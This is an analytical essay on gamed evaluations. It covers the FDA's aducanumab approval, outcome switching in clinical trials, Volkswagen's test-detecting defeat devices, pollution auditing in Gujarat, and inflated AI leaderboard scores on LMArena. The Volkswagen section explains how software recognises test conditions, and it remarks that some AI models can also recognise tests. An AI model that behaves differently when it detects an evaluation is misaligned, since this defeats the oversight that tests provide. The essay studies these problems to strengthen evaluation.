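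The FDA encourages its staff to advise companies, and frequent contact does not show that the verdict was wrong. The agency's treatment of its statisticians is more troubling. After they raised concerns in about October 2019, the joint working group stopped inviting them. A year later, the FDA and Biogen wrote a single briefing document for the outside advisers, who usually receive one from each side. Only the FDA's cancer office had used a joint document before, nine times. The statisticians first saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due. The FDA also asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it into the company's part of the document.

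The FDA's internal review, which the House committees obtained, found that the early contacts were appropriate given the need for treatments, but that the joint document was a mistake because FDA staff disagreed so deeply. Officials who had spent a year helping to build the case for the drug recommended its approval. Even if they acted in good faith, they would have found it hard to judge the case as an outsider would.

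### The advisers vote

On November 6, 2020, the FDA asked a committee of 11 outside experts four questions. Medthority's *FDA Advisory Committee negative towards aducanumab treatment for mild Alzheimer's disease* (2020) reports the votes on the first two, and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* reports the votes on the other two.

| Question, in brief | Yes | No | Uncertain |
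|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE alone provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Has Biogen shown an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the main evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The first question asked members to view EMERGE "without regard for" ENGAGE. That wording favored the drug because it set aside the main reason for doubt, but eight members still voted no.

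The committee never voted on whether removing plaque was likely to help patients. Dunn told members at the meeting that the FDA was not using amyloid as a surrogate for effectiveness.

### Approval on a different endpoint

For nine months the FDA considered the drug under its ordinary rules, which required evidence that it benefited patients. On April 7, 2021, an internal council of senior experts also gave an unfavorable opinion. Officials seriously considered accelerated approval only after that, and three weeks later they told Biogen about the new route. They did not ask the council or the outside committee about it. The head of the FDA's biostatistics office dissented, saying the evidence did not support approval of any kind. On June 7 the agency approved the drug because it reduced plaque.

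Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug center, gave the agency's reasons in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*. More than six million Americans had the disease, and no new type of drug for it had been approved since 2003. Aducanumab had reduced plaque in every trial that measured it, and higher doses and longer treatment reduced it more. Accelerated approval is meant for cases where some uncertainty about the benefit remains, and Biogen would have to run another trial to resolve it. *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021), a letter to the chair of the outside committee, said that FDA staff had discussed accelerated approval early in the drug's development. Dunn wrote that it had not come up at the November meeting because members were there to consider the clinical evidence.

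Nobody seriously disputed that the drug removed plaque, but there was disagreement over whether removing plaque helps patients. In its 2018 guidance, the FDA had found "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on such markers would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The agency told Congress that newer data had changed its assessment, including data from trials of two other antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, in which plaque removal accompanied slower decline. Some of those data appeared only after the advisers had met.

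That was a fair reason to reconsider the guidance, but ENGAGE was a counterexample, because plaque fell and patients did no better. Massie also found no compelling link within the trials between a patient's plaque loss and clinical outcome. A surrogate is most useful when nobody yet knows the clinical result. Here two large trials had already measured it, and the FDA turned to the surrogate because their results conflicted.

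The company had named its primary endpoint in advance and did not switch it. All the FDA's reviewers agreed that ENGAGE had failed on that endpoint. The FDA itself changed the endpoint on which it judged the drug after seeing the results, much as the Reagan administration had raised its standard of accuracy for seismic measurements.

### Withdrawal, and what later drugs found

Three members of the outside committee resigned in protest. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. The FDA at first approved the drug for all Alzheimer's patients, although the trials had enrolled only those at an early stage. A month later, the agency narrowed the label at Biogen's request.

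Several insurers then refused to pay for the drug, and in April 2022 Medicare, the federal program that covers most older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. The drug had earned only $3 million in 2021. In January 2024 Biogen (2024) announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial. The trial was supposed to resolve the FDA's "residual uncertainty" but ended without doing so. Biogen said that it had failed to find partners or outside funding, and that its decision was unrelated to the drug's safety or effectiveness.

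Lecanemab, which Biogen developed with the Japanese company Eisai, provided better evidence about the surrogate. In a trial of 1,795 patients, those on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on the same clinical scale, compared with 1.66 points for those on placebo. The difference of 0.45 points, or 27%, was highly statistically significant. AJMC (2024) reports that lecanemab received accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval that July, after this trial had confirmed a benefit, which is how the pathway is meant to work.

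Lecanemab's success makes the FDA's judgment about amyloid look better than it did in 2021 and makes the similar effect in EMERGE more believable. But it does not show that every drug that clears plaque will help. Another amyloid antibody, Roche's gantenerumab, failed to slow decline in two trials in 2022. It may have removed too little plaque, or plaque may be a poor guide to benefit. To be a reliable surrogate, plaque removal would have to predict which drugs work and roughly how well, and one clear success is not enough to show that it does.

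### Changed endpoints and public registers

Biogen had committed to an endpoint beforehand, so everyone could see that ENGAGE had failed. Researchers have often been freer to choose an endpoint afterward. If they measure a dozen outcomes and feature the one with the best result, someone who reads only the published paper cannot tell.

The usual remedy is for investigators to enter a trial's primary and secondary outcomes in a public, dated register before the trial begins. The United States created one such register, ClinicalTrials.gov, under a 1997 law. Some researchers now propose registering tests of AI models in advance as well.

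Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none was registered in advance, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 published from 2000 onward were registered in advance, and only 2 (8%) showed such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

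Other changes around 2000 could also explain the drop. Ordinary heart care improved, leaving less room for a new drug to help, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge both points and say that their data cannot prove that registration caused the drop. They did rule out some alternatives. For example, the share of trials that compared the drug with a placebo hardly changed, from 60% before 2000 to 64% after.

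The type of endpoint changed too. By a count from their tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a surrogate such as blood pressure or the width of an artery as the primary outcome, but only 4 of the 25 later ones did. Surrogates are often easier to improve, so this change could explain part of the decline, but not all of it, because the share of trials finding a benefit fell just as steeply among those that measured clinical outcomes such as death or stroke, from 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterwards.

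Registration probably contributed, but an 8% success rate is unlikely to be typical. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome.

Trial registers also work only if someone compares the entry with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared them for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that allow investigators to change an outcome if they declare the change, and the team counted declared changes as correct reporting.

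Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new. Many of the discrepancies may have been harmless, and the team did not try to judge motives. But 13 trials left out a planned primary outcome, which is hard to dismiss as a detail. An earlier review that the team cites found that changes to outcomes favored significant results in about half the trials where researchers could check.

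The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *New England Journal* had the best record of the five on primary outcomes, with 96% reported correctly, but its editors said they used their own judgment about which outcomes to report. Registration had made the changes visible, but the journals that had promised to enforce the rules often did not.

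### When a useless drug is worth testing

The economist Aleksey Tetenov analyzed companies' incentive to test useless drugs in a 2016 working paper, and Bates and colleagues developed the argument further.

Let α be the probability that a useless drug passes, C the cost of the trial and R the profit that approval brings. A company that knows its drug is useless has an expected profit of αR − C, so it gains on average by applying whenever

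αR > C.

Suppose α is 0.05, C is $50 million and R is $2 billion. Then αR is $100 million, and the company's expected profit is $50 million. On average, it loses $50 million 19 times out of 20 and makes $1.95 billion the other time.

To remove the incentive, the regulator has to set α no higher than C/R, which here is 2.5%. A stricter test also rejects more effective drugs. A standard trial that gives an effective drug an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level gives it only about 70% at 2.5%. But a lax test can let through many useless drugs. In an example from Bates and colleagues, companies test 20 useless drugs for every effective one. With α at 5% and an 80% pass rate for effective drugs, 56% of the approved drugs are useless.

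They apply the argument to three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, with total trial costs of $50 million:

| Rule for approval | Chance that a useless drug passes | Expected profit if R is $2 billion | R at which a useless drug breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both must succeed | 0.06% | −$49 million | $80 billion |
| One trial, with a stricter cut-off | 0.5% | −$40 million | $10 billion |
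| Two trials, either may succeed | 4.9% | +$49 million | $1 billion |

Requiring success in two trials deters almost every company from gambling on a drug. If success in either trial is enough, an ordinary profitable drug is worth the gamble. Bates and colleagues cite aducanumab as an extreme case in which the FDA approved a drug on evidence this weak, but the comparison is loose because the agency formally based its approval on the drug's effect on plaque.

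Letting a company choose its endpoints weakens the test in the same way. If the company could pick the best of 12 independent endpoints, α would rise from 5% to 46%, and a useless drug would break even at an R of about $110 million.

The argument depends on several strong assumptions. The company knows its drug is useless, cares only about its average profit and cannot tamper with the trial. The regulator follows a fixed rule. If a useless drug reaches the market, insurers pay for it, and the company faces no lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

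Companies seldom know that a drug is useless, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge, but they have many abandoned candidates that probably are. A risk-averse company is less willing to gamble on such a drug, so a rule strict enough to deter a risk-neutral company will deter it too. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents (2024)* studies risk-averse companies in more detail. How strict the rule must be also depends heavily on the assumed costs and profits. Tetenov calculated that an α of up to 15% would deter useless applications for an average drug, whereas Bates and colleagues looked at cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs.

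The paper proposes letting a company's permitted profit depend on the strength of its evidence. The regulator would set the limit by multiplying the cost of the trial by an e-value, a score that averages no more than 1 when a drug is useless and tends to grow when it works. A company with a useless drug could not expect to earn back more than it had spent, however large the market. The FDA does not limit drug prices or profits, so it could not adopt the scheme under its present rules.

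Aducanumab fits the basic model only in part. Biogen did not know that the drug was useless, and the drug may not have been. The company had also already paid for both trials when it decided to apply. The remaining costs were small compared with possible sales of $18 billion a year, so even a modest chance of approval made applying worthwhile. But Biogen misjudged R. It expected Medicare to cover more than 85% of the target patients, but Medicare declined to pay for most of them, so approval turned out to be worth very little.

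## Pollution tests: Volkswagen's cars and Gujarat's auditors

Unlike a drug, a car can be programmed to detect that it is being tested. For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars that kept their exhaust clean only while a laboratory was measuring it, so nobody had to falsify a reading. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the weak point was that auditors got their income from the factories they inspected. Four economists tested different rules there for choosing, paying and checking auditors, and their experiment gives unusually direct evidence on whether such rules work.

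### A known test on rollers

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm health and help to form ozone and fine particles. To certify a new model, a technician drives the car on rollers in a laboratory, where temperature and humidity are kept within set limits, and follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyze the exhaust. The European schedule, which dated from 1990, took 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometers at an average of 34 kilometers per hour. Because the schedule is fixed, results are comparable between cars, but every maker also knows in advance exactly what the car will have to do.

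Volkswagen's engine software detected when a car was being tested. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the violation notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which lists the inputs the software used: steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. Together, these inputs closely matched the conditions of the federal test. A car on rollers, for instance, can run for many minutes without anyone turning the steering wheel.

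When the inputs matched, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 40 times the standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Such software is a defeat device, which is illegal under American law. Makers of diesel engines have a motive to use one because they have to balance emission limits against the cost of the engine, the cost of running it and the risk of warranty claims, a trade-off described in a presentation from West Virginia University (2019).

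### Three diesel cars in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on American roads. The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on five routes in California: a highway, three city centers and a mountain road (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars then went through the official test at a state laboratory. The project cost the ICCT about $69,000.

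The limit was about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometer.

| Car | Official laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C (another maker) | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except on the mountain road (about 10 times) |

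The design ruled out several innocent explanations. The engineers had scanned all three cars for faults and found none. The laboratory test included a cold start, which normally raises emissions, while the road drives began with warm engines, so this difference should have lowered emissions on the road. Car C used the same general exhaust-cleaning technology as car B and mostly stayed within the limit, so a diesel car could meet the limit in ordinary traffic.

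The report did not name the makers, and it confined its conclusions to the three cars. The university confirmed that two were Volkswagens in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). A high reading on a mountain road was not in itself a violation, because the limit applied to the laboratory test. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the EPA and California's air regulator found the cause only after the road study had raised the question. In September 2015, 16 months after the report, Volkswagen admitted to using defeat devices, which in American cars went back to the 2009 model year. The university's presentation credits serendipity with "a major role" in the discovery. That is worrying, because the testing system was meant to catch such cheating routinely.

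Volkswagen said that 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) describes what followed. In the United States, the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy and obstruction of justice, among other crimes. It accepted a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and a civil penalty of $1.45 billion, and agreed to refit most of its diesel cars or take them off the road. By early 2019, no European Union (EU) member state had penalized a carmaker under the rules for approving cars, although Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi had paid €1.8 billion to two German states on other legal grounds. The group recalled more than eight million cars in the EU, mostly to update their software. Few results from repaired cars are public, but automobile clubs tested nine and found that NOx emissions had fallen by only about 25%.

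### When the tested object can recognize the test

Repeating a test reduces random error, but it doesn't help when the object being tested detects the test every time. The California laboratory ran car A through the official schedule twice and car B three times. The results agreed closely, but all were far below the cars' emissions on the road.

A simple calculation shows what does help. Let u be the chance that the software fails to recognize a given check as a test. The chance that at least one of n independent checks exposes the car is then

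1 − (1 − u)ⁿ.

If u is zero, a thousand checks find nothing. If u is 0.1, 22 checks have a 90% chance of exposing the car. If u is 1, a single check is enough. The West Virginia engineers were roughly in this last position, because Volkswagen had not prepared its cars to be measured on the open road.

Regulators can raise u by measuring cars in ordinary use or by changing the test without notice. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that, within days of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all carmakers it was adding tests to find defeat devices. Regulators can also examine the software itself. Since May 2016, a carmaker seeking approval in Europe has had to declare every way its software changes the emissions controls. ICCT's *Proposed New Type-Approval System for Motor Vehicles in the European Union* (2016) argues that access to the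 code is not enough, because some changes are legitimate (to protect a cold engine, for example) and an inspector cannot easily tell which. The ICCT wanted carmakers to have to convince independent experts that each change was necessary. Inspecting the inside of an AI model is even harder, which matters because some models can also recognize tests.

A maker can get much of the same benefit without detection software by tuning the car to the test schedule and preparing it carefully on the day. Under the old European test, some makers raised the tire pressure, adjusted the brakes or disconnected the alternator. The effect shows in emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2), which depend on fuel consumption. In 2001, new European cars emitted about 7% more CO2 on the road than in official tests. By 2016 the gap was about 40%, because official emissions had fallen by almost 31% and real ones by 9%.

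Other makers' diesel cars also emitted more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. When several European governments retested recent diesel models after the scandal, almost all the cars exceeded the limit on the road, some emitting more than ten times the limit. A European Parliament inquiry concluded that most makers had used defeat devices, but careful tuning and a gentle test must explain part of the excess, and road measurements alone are not enough to separate these causes from defeat devices. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition reports an estimate that excess NOx from diesel vehicles of all kinds caused 11,400 deaths in the EU in 2015.

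### Choosing and paying the tester in Europe

A carmaker needs approval from only one national authority to sell a model throughout the EU. At the time of the scandal, it could choose from 28, as the campaign group Transport & Environment (2016) pointed out. The authorities accredit companies called technical services, such as TÜV Nord in Germany, to do the testing. Carmakers also chose among these companies and paid them directly.

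Most tests took place in the makers' own laboratories. A maker could test a new model many times and invite the technical service only for the final run. Makers could therefore move the verdict without lying in two ways, by choosing the tester and by choosing when to stop testing. The Parliament's inquiry found that authorities and technical services carried out only the minimum checks the law required, and that the fees made up a significant part of their revenue. No one involved stood to gain from checking further. Scientists at the European Commission, the EU's executive, had reported in 2011 that NOx emissions were much higher on the road than in the laboratory, and the Commission started work on a road test that year. The road test was still unfinished when the American regulators made their accusation.

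Still, these payments did not cause Volkswagen's fraud. American makers tested their own cars without a witness, and the EPA repeated about 15% of the tests. Even an incorruptible tester who followed the standard schedule would have passed Volkswagen's cars. The commercial tie probably did its harm by giving testers no reason to try anything else.

In January 2016, the Commission proposed that carmakers stop paying technical services directly and instead pay fees into a common structure, which would fund the services' tests and later checks on cars in use. National governments deleted this proposal in May 2017, according to Transport & Environment's *MEPs and Commission must stand up for citizens*. The final deal that December left it out, according to DieselNet's *EU reaches agreement to strengthen vehicle type approval system*. Instead, the EU added regular audits of technical services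 and gave the Commission power to order recalls and fine carmakers up to €30,000 per car.

Better evidence supports the change to the test itself. From September 2017, new models had to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as a longer laboratory test. The road limit for diesel cars was at first 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometer, more than twice the laboratory limit of 80 and looser than the 128 the Commission had first proposed. Even so, by November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on the German market met it, whereas diesel cars built to the two previous standards had averaged around 800 and 450 milligrams on the road. Makers achieved this mainly by fitting better exhaust-cleaning equipment, without which the cars could not have passed.

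But the road test has published boundaries. It does not cover aggressive driving or temperatures below −7°C, so makers can tune cars to it too. Checks on cars already in use should limit this, because an authority can take a car from the road and drive it outside those boundaries. But few checks were planned in 2019. France, Spain and Luxembourg would each have to check about five models a year. A separate program from 2020 required one check for every 40,000 new registrations. A fifth of those checks had to cover emissions, which could mean three cars for the Netherlands. The Commission's own scientists planned to test another 40 to 50 models a year.

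A few checks can deter cheating if carmakers cannot predict them and the penalty is large. The maximum fine for a model that sold 100,000 cars would be €3 billion. But the European Court of Auditors could not yet judge whether actual fines would be large enough to deter carmakers, because the authorities had no history of fining them and the law contained little guidance.

### A rule that rewarded high readings

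In 2018 the Commission found carmakers pushing CO2 readings up after years of bringing them down. They switched because the readings were now used for a different purpose.

The EU limits the average CO2 emissions of new cars. The limit for 2021 was 95 grams per kilometer on the old laboratory test. For later years, the Commission proposed cuts of 15% by 2025 and 30% by 2030 from a 2021 baseline measured on the new laboratory test. It would convert the old limit to the new test by comparing cars' results on both. Carmakers therefore gained from low results on the old test, which counted towards the existing limit, and high results on the new one, which would loosen the future limits. *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans*, from the German research institute Oeko-Institut, had described this incentive in October 2017 and called it unintentional.

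Carmakers declare an emissions value, and an authority supervises a test to check it. On the old test, the declared value was typically about 4% below the measured one. For 114 vehicles approved under the new test, it was on average 4.5% above, according to *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, a report from the BVRLA, a British trade body. Commission scientists found some evidence that carmakers set up their test cars differently for the two tests. Transport & Environment, which had obtained the Commission's documents, reported that carmakers were running the new test with depleted batteries and altered gear changes, both of which increase fuel use.

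Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* gives an example of the effect. Suppose a car would emit 100 grams per kilometer in a properly run new test. An unfavorable set-up raises the measurement to 105, and the maker declares a still higher value, which brings the official figure to about 110. A required 15% cut from 110 allows 93.5 grams. If the maker then returns to normal testing, it has to reduce emissions by only 6.5% instead of 15%, and by 23% instead of 30% by 2030.

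Caution could explain some of the inflated declarations, because the test was new and a maker that declared too low a value risked failing a later check. But caution does not explain well why makers would set up cars to score low on one test and high on the other. Transport & Environment (2018) also inferred that the makers had colluded, because many countries tax cars on their CO2 emissions and a maker that inflated its figures alone would have been at a disadvantage. That is a reasonable ground for an investigation, but makers can respond to the same rule in the same way without an agreement.

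The Commission quickly decided to calculate the starting point from measured values, so that carmakers would gain nothing by declaring higher ones. It also decided to clarify the test conditions to give carmakers less room to inflate the measurements.

### Gujarat's auditors

We can't tell from the European cases how much it mattered that manufacturers paid the testers, because they did so everywhere. An experiment in western India had a comparison group. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked for two years with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator.

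Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit from a private firm. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The system had strong safeguards on paper. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

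The regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

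- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that firm.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but not which readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

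Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the college teams to a sample of plants under the old system. This gave them a fairly independent measure of actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
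| Excess of "compliant" readings in audits over repeat measurements, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Some plants were much cleaner than their audits indicated, which fits the suspicion that auditors were writing down a passing number without measuring.

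The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, and these firms reported more violations when the pool paid them. The result is therefore not explained by better auditors joining the reformed system.

About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. This result is less secure than the one on reporting, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

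Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points. The regulator's pattern of penalties probably explains this. It issued a closure warning or had a plant's utilities disconnected in more than 70% of cases where the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant exceeded it by less than half. Honest reports changed behavior at pollution levels well above the legal limit, where they were likely to lead to a serious penalty.

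### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Duflo and her colleagues would have needed many more plants to test each part separately. They also thought some parts, such as central payment without random assignment, were unlikely to work alone.

Some evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy helped. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. The researchers had not randomized the timing, so something else could have changed at the same time, but the jump was sharp and interrupted a downward trend. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped. Auditors who had recently had a repeat measurement at one plant under the old system became more accurate at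 other plants under that system, presumably because they realized that someone might check there too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Without random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. If only their pay had risen, auditors would probably have kept the extra money without doing better audits. This argument is persuasive, but it is economic reasoning and not a result of the experiment, so the experiment gives no estimate of what the EU's abandoned payment reform would have achieved by itself.

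### Few auditors and few clients

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, with hundreds of plants for them to audit. Many audit markets are much smaller, including the one for outside evaluation of advanced AI models.

Having few clients makes it more dangerous to let them choose and pay. Suppose an auditor earns the same amount from each of N clients and loses a client for a year by filing an unwelcome report. A false report then saves 1/N of a year's income. If inspectors recheck a share q of reports and always detect a false one, and detection costs the auditor V years of income, honesty pays only if

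qV > 1/N.

At Gujarat's 20% recheck rate, V has to exceed 0.05 years' income (less than three weeks') for an auditor with 100 clients, and 1.25 years' income for one with four. There is some empirical evidence of this effect in credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

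Central payment removes that pressure, so it should matter more in a small market. Random assignment is likely to achieve less there, because if only two or three firms can do the work, each will expect to meet the same client again and may hope for other business from it. A bonus based on which quartile an auditor falls in makes no sense for three firms. Rechecking is also harder when a test takes weeks of expert work, whereas the college teams in Gujarat could take another sample from the same pipe.

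One possible advantage of a small market is that a well-known auditor has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that concern for reputation can improve audits even when clients choose the auditor, but they note that, judging by recent American history, it is not enough without oversight. They also warn that their results cover only two years, and that the people doing the rechecks might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

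## AI leaderboards and inflated scores

AI developers usually want high scores on public benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) because high scores help sell their models. This gives them a reason to engage in benchmark inflation, which means producing scores that overstate a model's ability. A developer can enter many models and keep the best result, tune a model to the test, or train it on the questions. Developers are also tempted to make bigger claims, such as that artificial general intelligence has arrived.

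### From votes to a rating

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the best-known ranking of chatbots. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the resulting scores.

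A simple count of wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks chess players and sports teams. It gives each AI model a strength, π, and the probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

A computer finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings. Every 400 points multiplies a model's strength by ten, so a model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time, and one 17 points ahead about 52%. The method can compare two models that were never compared directly, provided comparisons with other models link them. It also assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs.

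### Meta's two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. In the launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, a Meta vice president reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* pointed out that it was not the version Meta had released.

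LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters, and announced changes to its own rules.

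LMArena then ranked the released version below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place. The research institute Epoch AI, which scores models across many benchmarks, still ranked it 15th of the 101 models it was tracking at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

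Meta's announcement was literally accurate, since it called the high-scoring version experimental. But a customer who chose Llama 4 for its rank would have downloaded a different model.

### Private entries and unequal data

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers were testing many unreleased variants on the leaderboard. The researchers combined several sets of records covering 2 million votes and 243 models. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. A developer could publish the best score and never reveal the others.

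Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome too. But they also tested the leaderboard directly by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

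Big developers also received more data. A company that runs its own model for the leaderboard sees every question visitors ask it, and LMArena showed some companies' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received a combined 29.7%.

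Such data can help a developer prepare because some questions recur, and about 7% of those from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data, then tested them on 500 Arena questions and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

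| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against a fixed opponent on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The extra training more than doubled the model's success on Arena questions but did not improve its exam results. Answering visitors' questions well is a real skill, so the gain was narrow but not all inflation. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* fairly objected that an AI judge had decided these contests, so the experiment could not show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

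LMArena also denied favoring large companies. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine in 2025. But companies that can afford to train dozens of variants benefit most from being allowed to enter them. LMArena added that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which seems inconsistent with its listing of the experimental Llama 4.

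### Choosing the best of 27

Suppose a developer enters N equally good variants. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, and the standard error is the typical size of that error. If Φ(x) is the chance that one variant's error is below x standard errors, the chance that all N are below x is

Φ(x)ᴺ.

A single variant has an 84% chance of scoring less than one standard error above its true score. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.84²⁷, or about 1%. On average, the highest of 27 scores is about two standard errors too high.

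When a model's opponents are about as good as it is, each percentage point of its win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points. LMArena would announce a privately tested model's score after 2,000 votes, when the standard error of the win rate is about 1.1 percentage points, or 8 rating points.

| Equally good variants entered | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In rating points after 2,000 votes |
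|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 17 |

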